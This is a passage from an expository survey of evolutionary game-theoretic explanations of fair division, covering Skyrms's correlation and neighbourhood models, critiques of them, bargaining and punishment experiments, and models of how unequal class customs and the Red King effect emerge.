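So far, players have met at random. Skyrms next supposes that players who use the same strategy meet more often than they would by chance, which he calls correlation. He measures it with a number *e*, which is 0 if players meet at random and 1 if they meet only players who use their own strategy. If a strategy's share of the population is *x*, a player who uses it meets another such player with probability *x* + *e*(1 − *x*). The probability of meeting a player who uses any other strategy falls by the fraction *e*.

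Correlation hurts greedy players because they meet each other more often and get nothing when they do. In a population without fair players, the number of greedy players falls until each again has an even chance of meeting a modest one. The decline stops there because both types then earn 1/3. With *e* at 1/5, this happens when 5/8 of the population is modest.

Now a few people start demanding half. They also have an even chance of meeting a modest player, and they meet each other with probability *e*. In both cases they get 1/2, so their average payoff is:

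(1/2 × 1/2) + (*e* × 1/2) = 1/4 + *e*/2

This is more than 1/3 whenever *e* is more than 1/6. With *e* at 1/5, fair newcomers earn 0.35 and everyone else about 0.33, so the newcomers spread. Skyrms shows in *Stability and Explanatory Significance of Some Simple Evolutionary Models* that at this level of correlation the population always ends up at the equal split if it starts with some fair players.

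The explanation now depends on whether people who make the same demand tend to meet. Kinship is one reason they might. Relatives tend to live near each other, and they may bargain alike because they share genes or learned from the same parents. Neighbours who copy each other will also come to behave alike. People may choose partners whose demands are compatible with their own, but this does not always pair people who make the same demand.

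Correlation can also arise from signals that mean nothing at first. Skyrms (2013), in *Natural Social Contracts*, reports that the basin of the equal split grows from 62 per cent to more than 98 per cent when players in the three-demand game can send one of three costless signals before they bargain. Players can make their demand depend on the signal they receive, so fair players come to find each other and greedy players to avoid each other. These patterns fade once the population settles, but they affect where it settles.

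### Bargaining with neighbours

Alexander and Skyrms tested the effect of neighbourhoods by placing 10,000 players on a 100 by 100 grid. Each player divided ten dimes with each of the eight surrounding players, then copied the most successful of them if that neighbour had earned more. The equal split took over in more than 99.5 per cent of runs from random starting points, in about 16 generations on average, compared with 46 under the replicator dynamics. All the failures began with fewer than 17 fair players.

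Unlike the earlier model, this one had players bargain with neighbours and copy only the most successful of them. Alexander and Skyrms tested these two changes separately and found that the equal split's success came from the fixed neighbourhoods. When each player instead got eight new partners from anywhere in the population in every generation, the equal split won only 6,833 of 10,000 runs, compared with 9,972 when neighbours stayed the same. When neighbours stayed the same but players could copy any neighbour who had done better than they had, with a preference for the most successful, the equal split won 9,973 runs.

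The payoffs at the edge of a patch of fair players show why. A fair player inside the patch gets 5 dimes from each of eight neighbours, or 40 in total. A player just across the border who demands 6 gets nothing from his three fair neighbours, so he gets only 30 even if the other five all demand 4. The fair players at the border copy the fair players behind them, and the patch spreads.

A player who demands 9 can do better for a while. With five neighbours who each demand 1, he gets 45 dimes, and everyone around him copies him, including some fair players. But once they all demand 9, they get nothing from each other. Fair players soon regain the positions they lost and gain others.

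In this model correlation develops as neighbours copy each other, so nobody has to assume it. The explanation is therefore considerably stronger for people who have to deal with whoever lives nearby. Alexander and Skyrms suggest that interaction among neighbours may be closer to the early stages of human culture than random meetings among strangers, although they describe both models as artificial.

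Skyrms reports that the equal split has no clear advantage when players can choose their partners by forming and dropping links. Greedy players link to modest ones and prosper, which tempts others to become greedy too. If the modest players become greedy, the greedy run out of people to exploit, but any of the three demands (modest, equal or greedy) may be the last one left, depending on how quickly players change partners and strategies.

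### How groups reach the better of two equilibria

Adam and Eve have to produce a cake before they can divide it. Skyrms models this earlier problem as a stag hunt, a game he takes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Two people who hunt stag together get 3 each, someone who hunts stag alone gets 0, and anyone who hunts hare gets 2 whatever the other does. Hunting stag together and hunting hare separately are both equilibria. Hume's rowers face the same kind of choice.

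Hunting stag is better than hunting hare, but riskier. When hunters meet at random, stag hunters do better only if more than two thirds of the population already hunt stag, so a population of hare hunters stays as it is. In a small population, occasional random changes of strategy eventually end stag hunting, and the population then spends nearly all its time hunting hare. In the bargaining game, the same kind of randomness favours the equal split.

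The stag hunt also exposes a gap in explanations that rely on repeated play, such as Binmore's. In *Evolution and the Social Contract*, Skyrms (2007) considers a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a 60 per cent chance of another round after each one. Some players always defect, while others play tit for tat, cooperating at first and then copying their partner's last move. Two tit-for-tat players get 7.5 each and two defectors get 5 each. If the two types meet, the defector gets 7 and the other player 4. Each strategy is therefore a best reply to itself, as in a stag hunt, and a population that starts evenly divided ends up defecting. The prospect of future rounds can sustain cooperation once it is common but does not explain how it became common.

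Skyrms describes several ways in which a population of hare hunters might come to hunt stag. One is the "secret handshake", which the economist Arthur Robson proposed in 1990. Suppose that a few newcomers send a signal that nobody else uses. They hunt stag with anyone who sends it back, and hare with everyone else. They get 3 when they meet each other and 2 when they meet anyone else, so they do better than the hare hunters and spread. Gauthier had to worry about cheats who pose as cooperators, but a hare hunter gains nothing by faking this signal, because he gets 2 either way. Once stag hunting is common, people have reason to continue even if they stop using the signal.

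Neighbourhoods can have a similar effect if people can see beyond the neighbours they interact with. Hare hunters who can see into the middle of a group of stag hunters will notice how well its members do and copy them. Choosing partners also helps if people change partners faster than they change strategies. Stag hunters then find each other and prosper before the safer returns from hunting hare can lead them to switch.

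Skyrms cites a 2012 model by Elliott Wagner in which players decide whether to hunt stag and then bargain over the catch. In this model, stag hunting with equal shares can evolve more easily than either stag hunting or equal sharing does alone. This is probably because modest players, who get only a third of the stag, may do better by hunting hare, which leaves greedy players with nobody to exploit.

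### Whether the result survives other patterns of meeting

Skyrms's calculation applies the same correlation to every strategy. D'Arms, Batterman and Gorny (1998), in *Game Theoretic Explanations and the Evolution of Justice*, ask why greedy players would accept being matched with each other. Fair players have reason to look for each other. Modest players get their share whoever they meet, so they have no reason to be selective. Greedy players get nothing when they meet each other and would rather meet modest players.

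D'Arms and colleagues simulated a population in which fair players sought each other out, with *e* at 1/5, while the others met at random. The mixture of greedy and modest players became a stable outcome again. By the earlier calculation, the mixture returns to half and half because greedy players no longer meet each other more often than chance. A fair newcomer then has only a 40 per cent chance of meeting a modest player and a 20 per cent chance of meeting another fair one, so she earns 0.30, less than the 1/3 everyone else gets. To do better than them, she would need *e* to be above 1/3, twice the level that was enough before.

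Next, D'Arms and colleagues let greedy players avoid each other as effectively as fair players found each other. The basin of the greedy and modest mixture grew by about 67 per cent. It grew by roughly another 13 per cent when they reduced players' payoffs for being selective, because modest players weren't selective and lost nothing. The size of this reduction was arbitrary, but larger reductions made the basin larger still.

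D'Arms and colleagues also question how often people have ever played anything like divide-the-cake. Real bargainers rarely have a referee who takes everything if they ask for too much. They allow that food might spoil while people argue over it, or that a fight might cost more than the food is worth. But people in such situations usually know each other, so they are more likely to choose their partners and less likely to meet at random.

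In his reply, Skyrms agrees that large changes in who meets whom can change the outcome, but proves that small ones do not when *e* is 1/5. He also suspects that if both kinds of selectiveness were strong enough, the greedy and modest mixture would become unstable again. Over the range D'Arms and colleagues tried, however, strengthening both only helped the mixture. Skyrms leaves the matter open and accepts that a complete explanation needs independent evidence that people met their own kind often enough.

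If more than 70 per cent of the population demands half, the equal split will take over even when players meet at random. Fair players then earn more than 0.35, modest players 1/3 and greedy players less than 0.2, so fair players will spread under any process in which the best-paid strategy grows, not just the replicator dynamics. This is a good explanation of why the custom lasts once most people follow it. Explaining how it became common is harder, and for that Skyrms needs the neighbourhoods or some other source of correlation.

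### Whether demanding half amounts to a sense of justice

In *Models and Reality*, Barrett, Eells and colleagues (1999) doubt that the model is about justice. Many people think an equal split would be unjust if one person did more of the work or needed the cake more. Ideas of justice also differ between societies, and Skyrms offers no evidence that they share a common core.

Barrett and colleagues suggest another reason why people might demand half. Adam may think that Eve is just like him and will demand whatever he demands. If so, half is the most he can ask for without losing the cake, and he would demand this fair share without thinking about fairness.

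They also point out that Skyrms considers only players who always make the same demand. If everyone instead tosses a coin each time to decide whether to demand 1/3 or 2/3, they average 1/3 each. A newcomer who always demands half gets only 1/4, so this population is stable too. With correlation, she would do better than the others only if *e* were more than 1/3. At 1/5, which was enough in Skyrms's model, she would get 0.30.

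Their main complaint is that Skyrms has shown little connection between the models and human history. In his *Reply to critics* (1999), Skyrms defends the replicator dynamics as a model of imitation and argues that the bargaining game applies broadly to social exchange. He considers it at least as important as the Prisoner's Dilemma for understanding the social contract. This is a fair defence of studying the game, since people constantly have to divide things, but it does not show that a habit of demanding half in a perfectly symmetrical case grew into a wider sense of justice.

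In the first edition of his book, in 1996, Skyrms offered his result on equal sharing only as "perhaps, a beginning of an explanation" of where the concept of justice comes from. He later wrote that he had chosen these words carefully and that his models "begin that story" without completing it. Read this way, the models show that a population can arrive at equal sharing without a plan, a contract or any idea of fairness, and they identify conditions that make this likely. The objections about justice then mostly concern how much remains to be explained.

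### Letting preferences evolve

A person with a sense of fairness does more than make a fixed demand. She may dislike unequal outcomes and change her demand when she learns what others will accept. In *Egalitarianism and Evolution* (2026), Torsell models how such a preference evolves. Some players care only about their own share. Others, whom Torsell calls inequity averse, also lose some utility for every unit of difference between the two shares, whichever player has more.

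The players divide 10 units and can demand 2.5, 5 or 7.5. If an inequity-averse player gets 2.5 and her partner 7.5, the gap is 5. With an aversion of 0.25 per unit of that gap, she values her share at only 1.25. Each pair plays 50 rounds. The players start with random expectations, update them by counting their partner's past demands, and always make the demand that looks best for the next round. Their reproductive success depends on how much they received, not on how satisfied they were with it.

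| Average total over 50 rounds | Partner is selfish | Partner is inequity averse |
|---|---|---|
| **Selfish player** | 228 | 223 |
| **Inequity-averse player** | 236 | 234 |

Inequity-averse players do better with either kind of partner, so they take over even if they start out rare. In simulations with 200 players, they took over in 990 of 1,000 runs, and the other ten runs all started with very few inequity-averse players.

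Inequity-averse players do better than selfish ones for two reasons. Two inequity-averse players settle on compatible demands after about 3 rounds on average, while two selfish players take about 6 and waste more along the way. An inequity-averse player is also slow to accept the smaller share, so when she and a selfish partner settle on an unequal split, she gets the larger share more often than he does.

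In Torsell's model, players meet at random and do not know their partners' types, so the model does not rely on correlation. An earlier model by Kim and Lee favoured inequity aversion only when players could tell whom they were facing. Torsell's model also comes closer to what Barrett and colleagues asked for, since a dislike of inequality is more like a sense of fairness than a fixed demand is.

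But the advantage nearly vanishes when the unequal demands are 4 and 6. The players also never plan ahead, so nobody can hold out for the large share, hoping to teach a partner to accept the small one. Torsell stresses that the population contains only two types of people and that they play only one kind of game. A preference that helps in this game might do harm in others. The model therefore shows that a taste for equality can evolve among selfish people, but does not predict how common it will be.

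### Bargainers in unequal positions

All these models put the players in the same position, and the case for the equal split depends heavily on this. Torsell mentions work by the philosopher Justin Bruner and others on bargainers with unequal disagreement points. Suppose boat owners and deckhands divide 100 dollars from each trip. Without the other, an owner could earn 30 dollars and a deckhand nothing. Nash's rule and Gauthier's would both give the owner 65 dollars and the deckhand 35, rather than 50 each.

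If people can make their demands depend on their position, both divisions are stable. In a population where owners demand 65 and deckhands 35, the demands are always compatible, and anyone who asks for more gets only what they could earn without an agreement. The same is true of every division that gives the owner more than 30 and the deckhand something. The Darwinian veil no longer applies, because people who demand 65 no longer meet others who demand 65. So we cannot use a result about symmetrical players to predict which of these customs will evolve, and even if one has survived, that would not show that it is fair.

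Customs that depend on position can still treat people alike if everyone takes both positions in turn. Skyrms describes a convention that the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price proposed for animals competing over territory, in which the owner fights and the intruder retreats. An animal that loses by this rule may gain by it later, but a deckhand who never becomes a boat owner has no chance to gain from the other position. O'Connor (2022) reports in *Why Natural Social Contracts are Not Fair* that equal sharing is no longer the expected outcome when the positions belong to permanent social groups.

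## Whether people behave as these theories predict

Skyrms treats it as uncontroversial that two people with equal claims to a cake will share it equally. As evidence he cites an experiment in *Two-person bargaining* (Nydegger and Owen 1974), in which every pair of students asked to divide a dollar split it evenly. Two other versions of the experiment are more informative about the bargaining rules that Gauthier and Binmore use.

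### Dividing a dollar

Sixty male students took part, with ten pairs in each version. The two players sat across a table and could talk freely. If they failed to agree, neither got any of the money. In the second version, the first player could not receive more than 60 cents. In the third, the players divided 60 poker chips, each worth 2 cents to the first player and 1 cent to the second. The table shows the results in cents, with the first player's share first. The predictions assume that utility rises in proportion to money.

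| | Nash's rule | Gauthier's rule | What all ten pairs chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One dollar** | 50 and 50 | 50 and 50 | 50 and 50 |
| **One dollar, first player capped at 60 cents** | 50 and 50 | 37.5 and 62.5 | 50 and 50 |
| **60 chips of unequal value** | 60 and 30 | 60 and 30 | 40 and 40 |

The cap lowers the first player's maximum claim, so under Gauthier's rule it should cost him 12.5 cents, but the students ignored it. In the third version, both rules give each player 30 chips because neither rule compares one person's utility with another's. But the students compared their winnings and gave up a combined 10 cents to make them equal.

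Gauthier can answer that his theory describes ideally rational bargainers who take no interest in each other's gains. But he also wants the terms to be rational from each actual person's standpoint, and these people measured a fair concession differently. Binmore's egalitarian rule fits all three results if the two students' social indices were equal, which is plausible for strangers at the same university. He predicts that people will follow Nash's rule in the long run. That rule fails in the third version, though a single session is too short for customs to change.

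Later experiments also found that people compare their gains in money. Some pairs agreed on an equal split even though one of them would have done better with no agreement. This is hard for any theory of mutual advantage to explain, because the deal left that person worse off. But when people in identical positions had to bargain without talking, some groups settled on unequal customs, as Skyrms's models predict.

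### Shares in proportion to worth

The students had done nothing to earn the dollar, but when people have contributed different amounts, or differ in status or need, they often think unequal shares are fair. Since the 1960s, social psychologists have summed up their experiments on this in an equity law, which Binmore traces to Aristotle. According to this law, people divide a gain in proportion to each person's perceived worth. If people think Adam's work was worth twice Eve's, he gets 80 dollars of a 120-dollar gain and she gets 40.

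The equity law has the same form as Binmore's egalitarian rule, with perceived worth as the social index. Binmore takes this as evidence that modern fairness norms are egalitarian rather than utilitarian, because under his utilitarian rule a person with a higher index gets less.

The law fits almost any result because, whatever Adam and Eve each gain, some ratio of worth will make the division fair. Psychologists say that what counts as worth depends heavily on the context. Binmore agrees that the law needs a theory to predict the ratio. His theory is that culture adjusts perceived worth until it reflects bargaining power.

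Experiments on unequal disagreement points give this prediction mixed support. People are strongly drawn to the equal split when experimenters assign the better position at random, but they tend to settle nearer to Nash's rule or a proportional division when they have to earn their positions. So people seem to care how someone got their bargaining power as well as how much they have. Binmore could reply that culture supplies different indices for earned and unearned advantages, but he would then need to explain why it does if fairness only reflects power.

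### What people call fair after practice

In *Focal Points and Bargaining*, Binmore, Swierzbinski and colleagues (1993) tested whether people's ideas of fairness persist with practice. Players simultaneously demanded lottery tickets, each giving a 1 per cent chance of winning 10 dollars. They changed partners after every game and spent half their time in each of two unequal roles. An equal division gave each role 4.1 tickets. Nash's rule gave 8.4 and 2.9, Kalai and Smorodinsky's gave 6.8 and 3.4, and the division with the largest total gave 9.9 and 2.1.

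In ten practice games, a computer trained each group of 12 players towards one of these four outcomes. The players then played 40 games against each other. The experimenters had made it uncertain whether demands near the limit would succeed, so only a small range of outcomes, including the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky outcomes, were equilibria.

All four kinds of training worked at first. But groups that had learned to divide equally, or to maximize the total, abandoned these outcomes and moved to an equilibrium. The typical player responded to differences worth a fraction of a penny. Afterwards, the typical member's view of what was fair closely matched what their group had ended up demanding.

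This experiment is some of the best evidence for Binmore's view that people's ideas of fairness adapt to whatever outcome is stable. People may have been defending what they had just done, but even then their idea of fairness was flexible enough to let them. The experiment cannot decide between Nash's rule and Gauthier's (here the same as Kalai and Smorodinsky's), because the outcomes of both rules were in the stable range.

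A later experiment, reported in Binmore and Swierzbinski's *A Little Behavioralism Can Go a Long Way* (2006), was less favourable. Players made offers until they agreed, and delay cost one of them more than the other. Depending on who was more patient, the equilibrium was either 4 units each or 8 and 2. Players trained on an unequal division moved steadily towards equality when that was the equilibrium, but players trained on equality barely moved when the equilibrium was 8 and 2. Binmore and Swierzbinski suggest that some people are slow to learn that the fair outcome they are used to does not suit the new game. However, the players had only 16 games in which to learn, so the experiment cannot show whether they were slow or would never have changed.

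### Cooperation that fades

In one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas and similar games about shared goods, novices cooperate a little more than half the time. As they play more games with changing partners, cooperation falls until about 90 per cent of them defect, which Binmore says takes about ten games. He uses this decline as evidence against the idea, which Gauthier's theory needs, that people have an inner commitment to cooperate.

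The decline does not refute Gauthier, because constrained maximizers also defect when they expect others to. Anonymous players cannot read each other's dispositions, and a few defectors could lead everyone else to expect defection. To tell whether players defect for this reason or because they have learned to be selfish, we need to know what they would do if others cooperated.

Andreozzi (2022), in *Ken Binmore*, reviews experiments in which researchers asked players how much they would give for each amount that the rest of their group might give. More than half said they would give more if others did, and only about 30 per cent would give nothing regardless. This supports the idea that cooperation declines because conditional cooperators are disappointed. So does the "restart effect", in which players who have almost stopped contributing begin again when they join a new group. People who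 had simply learned that they earn more by giving nothing would have no reason to start again.

Two later studies favour Binmore. In 2016, Burton-Chellew and colleagues had people play with computers that contributed at random. Many matched what the computers gave even though no other person would benefit, which suggests that they had misunderstood the game. In 2020, Andreozzi and colleagues asked players in every round, instead of only at the start, how much they would give in response to what others gave. Most players were conditional cooperators early on, but by the tenth round about 60 per cent were purely selfish. Disappointment with others alone cannot explain this, because players became less willing to give even if others gave generously.

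That still leaves about 40 per cent who had not become purely selfish. Binmore and Swierzbinski also find that roughly a tenth of players seem unaffected by strategic considerations, however much they play. The theory that everyone eventually learns to maximize their own winnings is therefore too simple, though it describes most players fairly well.

### Refusing unfair offers

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other can only accept or refuse. If the second player refuses, both get nothing. A second player who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, so the proposer could safely offer almost nothing.

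People do not play this way. Guala (2012) reports in *Reciprocity* that players in North America and western Europe offer 30 to 40 per cent on average, and that the most common offer is half. Players refuse offers of 30 per cent or less about half the time. Larger sums and repeated play with new partners make little difference.

Many economists conclude from refusals in the ultimatum game that people will pay to punish unfairness. Binmore replies that every division is a Nash equilibrium of the game, as long as proposers expect second players to refuse anything less, and that people may have little chance to learn to play differently. Andreozzi illustrates this with a simple version in which the proposer can offer to split 4 euros equally or offer 1 and keep 3. Suppose 90 per cent of second players would refuse the unequal offer. A proposer who makes it averages 30 cents, compared with 2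 euros for a fair offer, so proposers quickly learn to be fair. If 90 per cent of proposers are already fair, a second player who stops refusing unfair offers gains only 10 cents per game on average. The habit of refusing therefore disappears slowly, and once every offer is fair, second players lose nothing by keeping it.

In one of Binmore's simulations, players dividing 40 dollars stayed near their original custom for about 5,000 rounds, while laboratory experiments often last about ten. Such slow change explains how selfish learners could keep refusing low offers, but it also makes Binmore's position hard to test. Guala, who is otherwise sympathetic to Binmore's side, objects that one can always claim the behaviour would vanish after a few thousand more rounds.

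Comparisons between societies offer a better test. Joseph Henrich and colleagues ran the ultimatum game in 15 small-scale societies. Average offers ranged from about a quarter of the money among the Machiguenga of Peru to more than half among the Lamalera whale hunters of Indonesia. This variation fits Binmore's view that newcomers to a laboratory game follow, out of habit, whatever norm their own society uses in similar situations. The variation also counts against the idea that everyone has the same taste for equal shares, but a defender of unselfish preferences can reply that people learn these preferences from their society too.

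### Paying to punish

Punishment can reverse the decline in cooperation. The economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter let players pay a small amount to take a larger amount from anyone who had contributed too little to a shared good. Many players paid to punish, even when they would never meet the offender again, and contributions rose. In similar experiments, bystanders who had lost nothing also paid to punish, although this did not always increase cooperation.

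Gintis and others use the name strong reciprocity for this willingness to reward cooperators and punish cheats at one's own expense. Under weak reciprocity, which Binmore relies on, people reward and punish others only because they benefit in the long run.

Binmore and Swierzbinski argue that a little unselfish motivation is enough to explain the experimental results. Suppose each of ten players would pay 10 cents to take 30 cents from whoever contributed least. That player would lose $2.70, and the others would pay only 10 cents each. Nobody wants to contribute least, so everyone contributes fully and nobody has to pay. Binmore and Swierzbinski also ask whether people would stop punishing strangers once they saw that they gained nothing by it. The evidence so far suggests they would not, since Guala cites an experiment in which punishment became more common over 50 rounds.

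But most of these experiments protect punishers from revenge. When players could retaliate, they avenged about a quarter of the punishments. Cooperation then fell much as it does without punishment, and players' earnings were among the lowest in any experiment of this kind. Guala concludes that the laboratory results are good evidence about people's motives but not about what sustains cooperation outside the lab.

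### How foragers share and punish

Outside the laboratory, the most relevant evidence comes from hunter-gatherers. Binmore says that all the purely foraging societies anthropologists have studied, including those in the Kalahari, Greenland, Australia and Brazil, have similar social contracts, under which they tolerate no bosses and share food, especially meat, very equally. He infers that the basic structure of fairness is part of human biology.

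The similarity among foraging societies counts in favour of Binmore's claim that leaderless groups tend to share equally. It is weaker evidence for a biological explanation, because foragers might have developed similar customs in response to similar problems. Foragers everywhere face unreliable hunting and have little means of storing wealth, and Binmore himself says that a society's contract depends closely on how its people make a living. Seabright adds that such societies can share material goods equally and still have marked differences in status.

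Foragers' ways of dealing with cheats fit Binmore's theory better than Gintis's. The anthropologist Polly Wiessner recorded 171 episodes of punishment among the Ju/'hoansi of the Kalahari, mostly criticism and mockery. Only 8 per cent harmed the punishers, even counting damaged friendships as harm, and none of these cases concerned sharing or economic free-riding. Wiessner cautiously took her evidence to favour strong reciprocity, but Guala argues that the punishers lost almost nothing material. Among the Hadza of Tanzania, people usually deal with a lazy or stingy neighbour by moving camp.

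Guala also retells the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's story about the Mbuti of central Congo, who hunt by driving animals into a line of nets. A man named Cephu secretly placed his net in front of the others' and caught the first animal. The other hunters ridiculed him, and one suggested that he leave if he thought himself too important to be their equal. Cephu's group was too small to hunt alone, so he apologized. The others gained by punishing him, because they took all his meat and ate it. Later one of them brought his family some food.

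Some critics disputed Guala's reading of this evidence. In a reply, *Strong reciprocity is real*, Guala accepts that people have the motives Gintis describes, and that nobody has properly measured the losses and gains from punishment outside the laboratory. Costly punishment may therefore matter more than it seems. For now, Gintis has good evidence that the disposition exists but little evidence that foragers' cooperation depends on it.

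### Whether cooperation needs unselfish motives

Seabright thinks cooperation must depend on unselfish motives of some kind. He had posed a dilemma for Binmore about how closely foragers watched each other. He avoids it himself by accepting that monitoring was loose and dropping the assumption that people were selfish. Hunters often split up in the forest, and one who found honey could eat some and hide the rest. Fear of punishment would not have stopped him from doing this, but a disposition to repay kindness might have.

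On this account, a sense of justice grew out of reciprocity. If Eve feeds Adam when he is hungry, he can repay her most usefully by feeding her when she is hungry. To do that, he has to imagine her situation and compare it with his own, which Seabright calls an embryonic theory of justice. Justice would then have helped enforce cooperation, whereas for Binmore it only helps people choose among arrangements they can already enforce.

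Don Ross thinks Gintis ignores the role of scale in Binmore's theory, and he makes the same complaint about Seabright in *Evolutionary game theory and the normative theory of institutional design*. He adds that both overlook what Binmore requires of a theory meant to guide reform. According to Seabright, Ross also doubts that departures from self-interest are large, systematic or reliable enough to support a theory of justice. For instance, few people give so much to charity that it hurts. Binmore and Ross both appeal to Hume's advice that institutions should be able to withstand knaves.

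Seabright agrees that the departures are small but thinks they have large effects. If a few people reliably repay kindness, selfish people have a reason to imitate them to win others' trust. He also thinks Hume's advice is ambiguous. Courts and police forces can survive a few knaves, but they would collapse if every judge and officer were a knave, because a corrupt officer has reason to worry only if the judge may be honest.

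Binmore and Swierzbinski give Seabright some unintended support. They discuss experiments in which workers repaid generous wages with extra effort, although employers could not identify shirkers. In the tenth and last round, 16 of 26 workers made only the minimum effort. Binmore and Swierzbinski explain this with a model in which a small fraction of players reciprocate until someone breaks the pattern, and selfish players copy them until near the end. They offer the model to show how little they need to change the assumption of selfishness, but without the reciprocating players, everyone in it would shirk from the start.

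In *Social norms or social preferences?*, Binmore (2010) still holds that social norms are better understood as ways of choosing an equilibrium than as signs of concern for others. He may be right about most dealings among people who know each other well, since self-interest and reciprocity call for the same behaviour there. The difference matters more when reformers want to improve compliance. Binmore's theory implies that they should monitor people more closely or increase penalties. But Seabright cites some evidence that heavier penalties for tax evasion can reduce compliance, because honest taxpayers take them as a sign that many others are cheating.

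### Recognizing who will cooperate

Reciprocators, like Gauthier's constrained maximizers, do best if they can find each other. Seabright takes up a suggestion by the psychologists Michael Owren and Jo-Anne Bachorowski that smiling and laughter evolved as signs of goodwill. In laboratory studies, many people could not reliably tell a spontaneous smile from a good actor's, but nearly everyone could tell real laughter from acted laughter. Owren and Bachorowski suggest that laughter evolved later, after people had learned to fake smiles.

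This is only indirect evidence for Gauthier. Laughter may show that Adam likes Eve, but he could like her and still cheat her when nobody is watching. A more direct test is to have people predict what others will do. In 1993, Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan let strangers talk for half an hour before playing a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma in private. The players predicted each other's choices better than chance.

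Translucency means only that people judge others' dispositions better than chance, but Gauthier's argument requires more. Suppose people judge both types equally well, and two constrained maximizers cooperate only if each independently recognizes the other. With the payoffs from his model, people must then be right at least 73 per cent of the time for constraint to be advantageous, even if everyone else is a constrained maximizer. If only half of the others are, they must be right about 79 per cent of the time. People may be this accurate about friends and colleagues, whom they have watched for years. But they also expect to deal with these people again, so Binmore can explain their cooperation without any special disposition.

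## Stable arrangements that favour one group

Rawls complained that bargaining without moral limits rewards threat advantage, which is the power to get better terms because a failure to agree would hurt the other side more. Suppose Adam and Eve can earn 100 dollars together and nothing apart. Under Nash's rule they take 50 each. If Adam can credibly threaten to burn down Eve's barn, worth 40 dollars, unless she accepts his terms, the disagreement point becomes 0 for him and −40 for her. The same rule then gives him 70 dollars and her 30. Eve does better by accepting than by refusing, and better even than if she had never met Adam. The division is also Pareto-optimal. LaCroix and O'Connor (2022) explain in *Power by Association* that Nash came to interpret the disagreement point as the result of threats.

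Adam could get the same 70 dollars without threatening anyone. If he could earn 40 dollars alone and Eve could earn nothing, cooperation would add 60, and his half of that would bring him to 70. Gauthier's proviso rules out the threat to the barn but not the advantage of the outside job. Rawls's complaint arguably applies to both, since neither gives Adam a better claim to what he and Eve produce together.

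### How a meaningless marker can divide a society

Shares can become this unequal even when nobody makes threats and everyone has the same fallback. *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model* (Axtell, Epstein and Young 2000) shows this in a simulation of 50 dark players and 50 light ones who were otherwise identical. Players met at random to play divide-the-cake, each demanding 30, 50 or 70 per cent. They remembered what earlier partners of each colour had demanded and made the demand that would have done best against those partners, except that one time in five they chose at random.

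Suppose a light player remembers ten dark partners, of whom five demanded 70, three demanded 50 and two demanded 30. Against them, demanding 30 would have earned an average of 30, demanding 50 would have earned 25 and demanding 70 only 14. So the light player demands 30 from the next dark partner. Dark players who have met many such light players do best to demand 70, which gives light players more reason to expect that demand. A few chance encounters can start this process, which then sustains itself.

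In one run, players of each colour had learned to share equally among themselves after 225 periods, but dark players took 70 per cent whenever they met light ones. In another, dark players dominated in the same way, but light players failed to settle on any custom among themselves, an outcome Axtell and colleagues call "a divided underclass oppressed by a unified elite". In a third, equal sharing prevailed everywhere. These are single runs, so they show that classes can emerge but not how often.

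Equal sharing can still prevail in the very long run, as Peyton Young had found for a population without markers. But escapes from a class system were too rare for Axtell and colleagues to study systematically, even with only ten players of each colour, so people living under such a custom might never see it end.

The custom is stable because a light player who demands half from a dark one gets nothing. It wastes nothing, and both sides do better than if they refused to deal with each other. In *The Origins of Unfairness* (2019), the philosopher Cailin O'Connor explores many models of this kind and concludes that unfair customs can emerge wherever people recognize social categories, treat members of different categories differently and learn to do what benefits them.

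### Smaller groups and better fallbacks

If the two groups are the same size and equally placed, each is as likely as the other to come out ahead. This changes when one group is smaller. Suppose 20 people meet at random, 18 from the majority and two from the minority. A minority member meets someone from the majority in 18 of every 19 encounters, while a majority member meets someone from the minority in only two. Minority members therefore learn about the majority nine times as fast as majority members learn about the minority.

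Suppose also that people can demand 4, 5 or 6 out of 10, and that at first they make each demand equally often. Demanding 4 then earns 4 on average, demanding 5 earns about 3.3 and demanding 6 earns 2. Both groups therefore have reason to begin by demanding 4 from each other, but the minority learns this first. By the time majority members have much experience of the minority, most minority members are demanding 4, so majority members do best by demanding 6. The majority gets the larger share because it learns more slowly.

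The philosopher Justin Bruner named this the cultural Red King effect, after a similar advantage that biologists had found for slowly evolving species. He simulated it in *Minority (dis)advantage in population games*. When the groups were the same size, they ended up sharing equally in nearly 60 per cent of runs, and each group got the larger share in about 20 per cent. When the minority was 1 per cent of the population, the majority got the larger share in about 62 per cent of runs and the minority in fewer than 7 per cent.

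The effect depends on which demands are possible. O'Connor (2017), in *The Cultural Red King Effect*, found that it reverses when the unequal demands are 2 and 8, because demanding a sure 2 is no longer attractive at first. The minority then gains a slight advantage, though equal sharing is the most common result. If people dislike risk, a small but certain share looks better and the majority regains its advantage. This matters because poorer people tend to be more risk-averse.

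Suspicion of strangers has a similar effect. With demands of 3, 5 and 7 and a majority of 90 per cent, the majority came to take the larger share in 20 per cent of runs when people started with no bias about how to treat the other group. This rose to about 85 per cent as people became more likely to open by demanding 7.

*On the emergence of minority disadvantage* (Mohseni, Rubin and O'Connor 2021) reports a test of the Red King effect with 112 people in 14 sessions. Minority members earned less than majority members, but players could demand only 4 or 6, so nobody could propose an equal split. The experiment supports the claim that group size can affect how real people learn to bargain, but not that it would overcome the strong attraction of equal shares when these are available.

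A better fallback helps for a different reason. In an example adapted from LaCroix and O'Connor, Adam and Eve belong to different groups and each remembers the other's last four demands. Eve has demanded 5, 6, 6 and 6, and Adam has demanded 4 every time. If neither has a fallback, Adam's best choice is to demand 4, which would have earned him a total of 16 against Eve's last four demands. Demanding 5 would have earned him 5, and demanding 6 would have earned him nothing. Eve's best choice is 6, so she gets 6 and he gets 4 from then on.

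Now suppose Adam gets 4 whenever they fail to agree, while Eve still gets nothing. Demanding 5 would have earned him 17, because he would have received 5 once and his fallback of 4 three times. So he demands 5, Eve demands 6 and they fail to agree. He is no worse off than if he had given in, but she gets nothing. In the second round, all three demands look equally good to him, so he picks one at random. If he picks 4 or 5, they settle into equal shares. The table shows what happens if he picks 6.

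| Round | Adam remembers | Adam demands | Eve remembers | Eve demands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 6, 6, 6 | 5 | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 6 |
| 2 | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 4, 4, 4, 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 6, 6, 6, 5 | 5 | 4, 4, 5, 6 | 4 |
| 4 | 6, 6, 5, 4 | 5 or 6 | 4, 5, 6, 5 | 4 |

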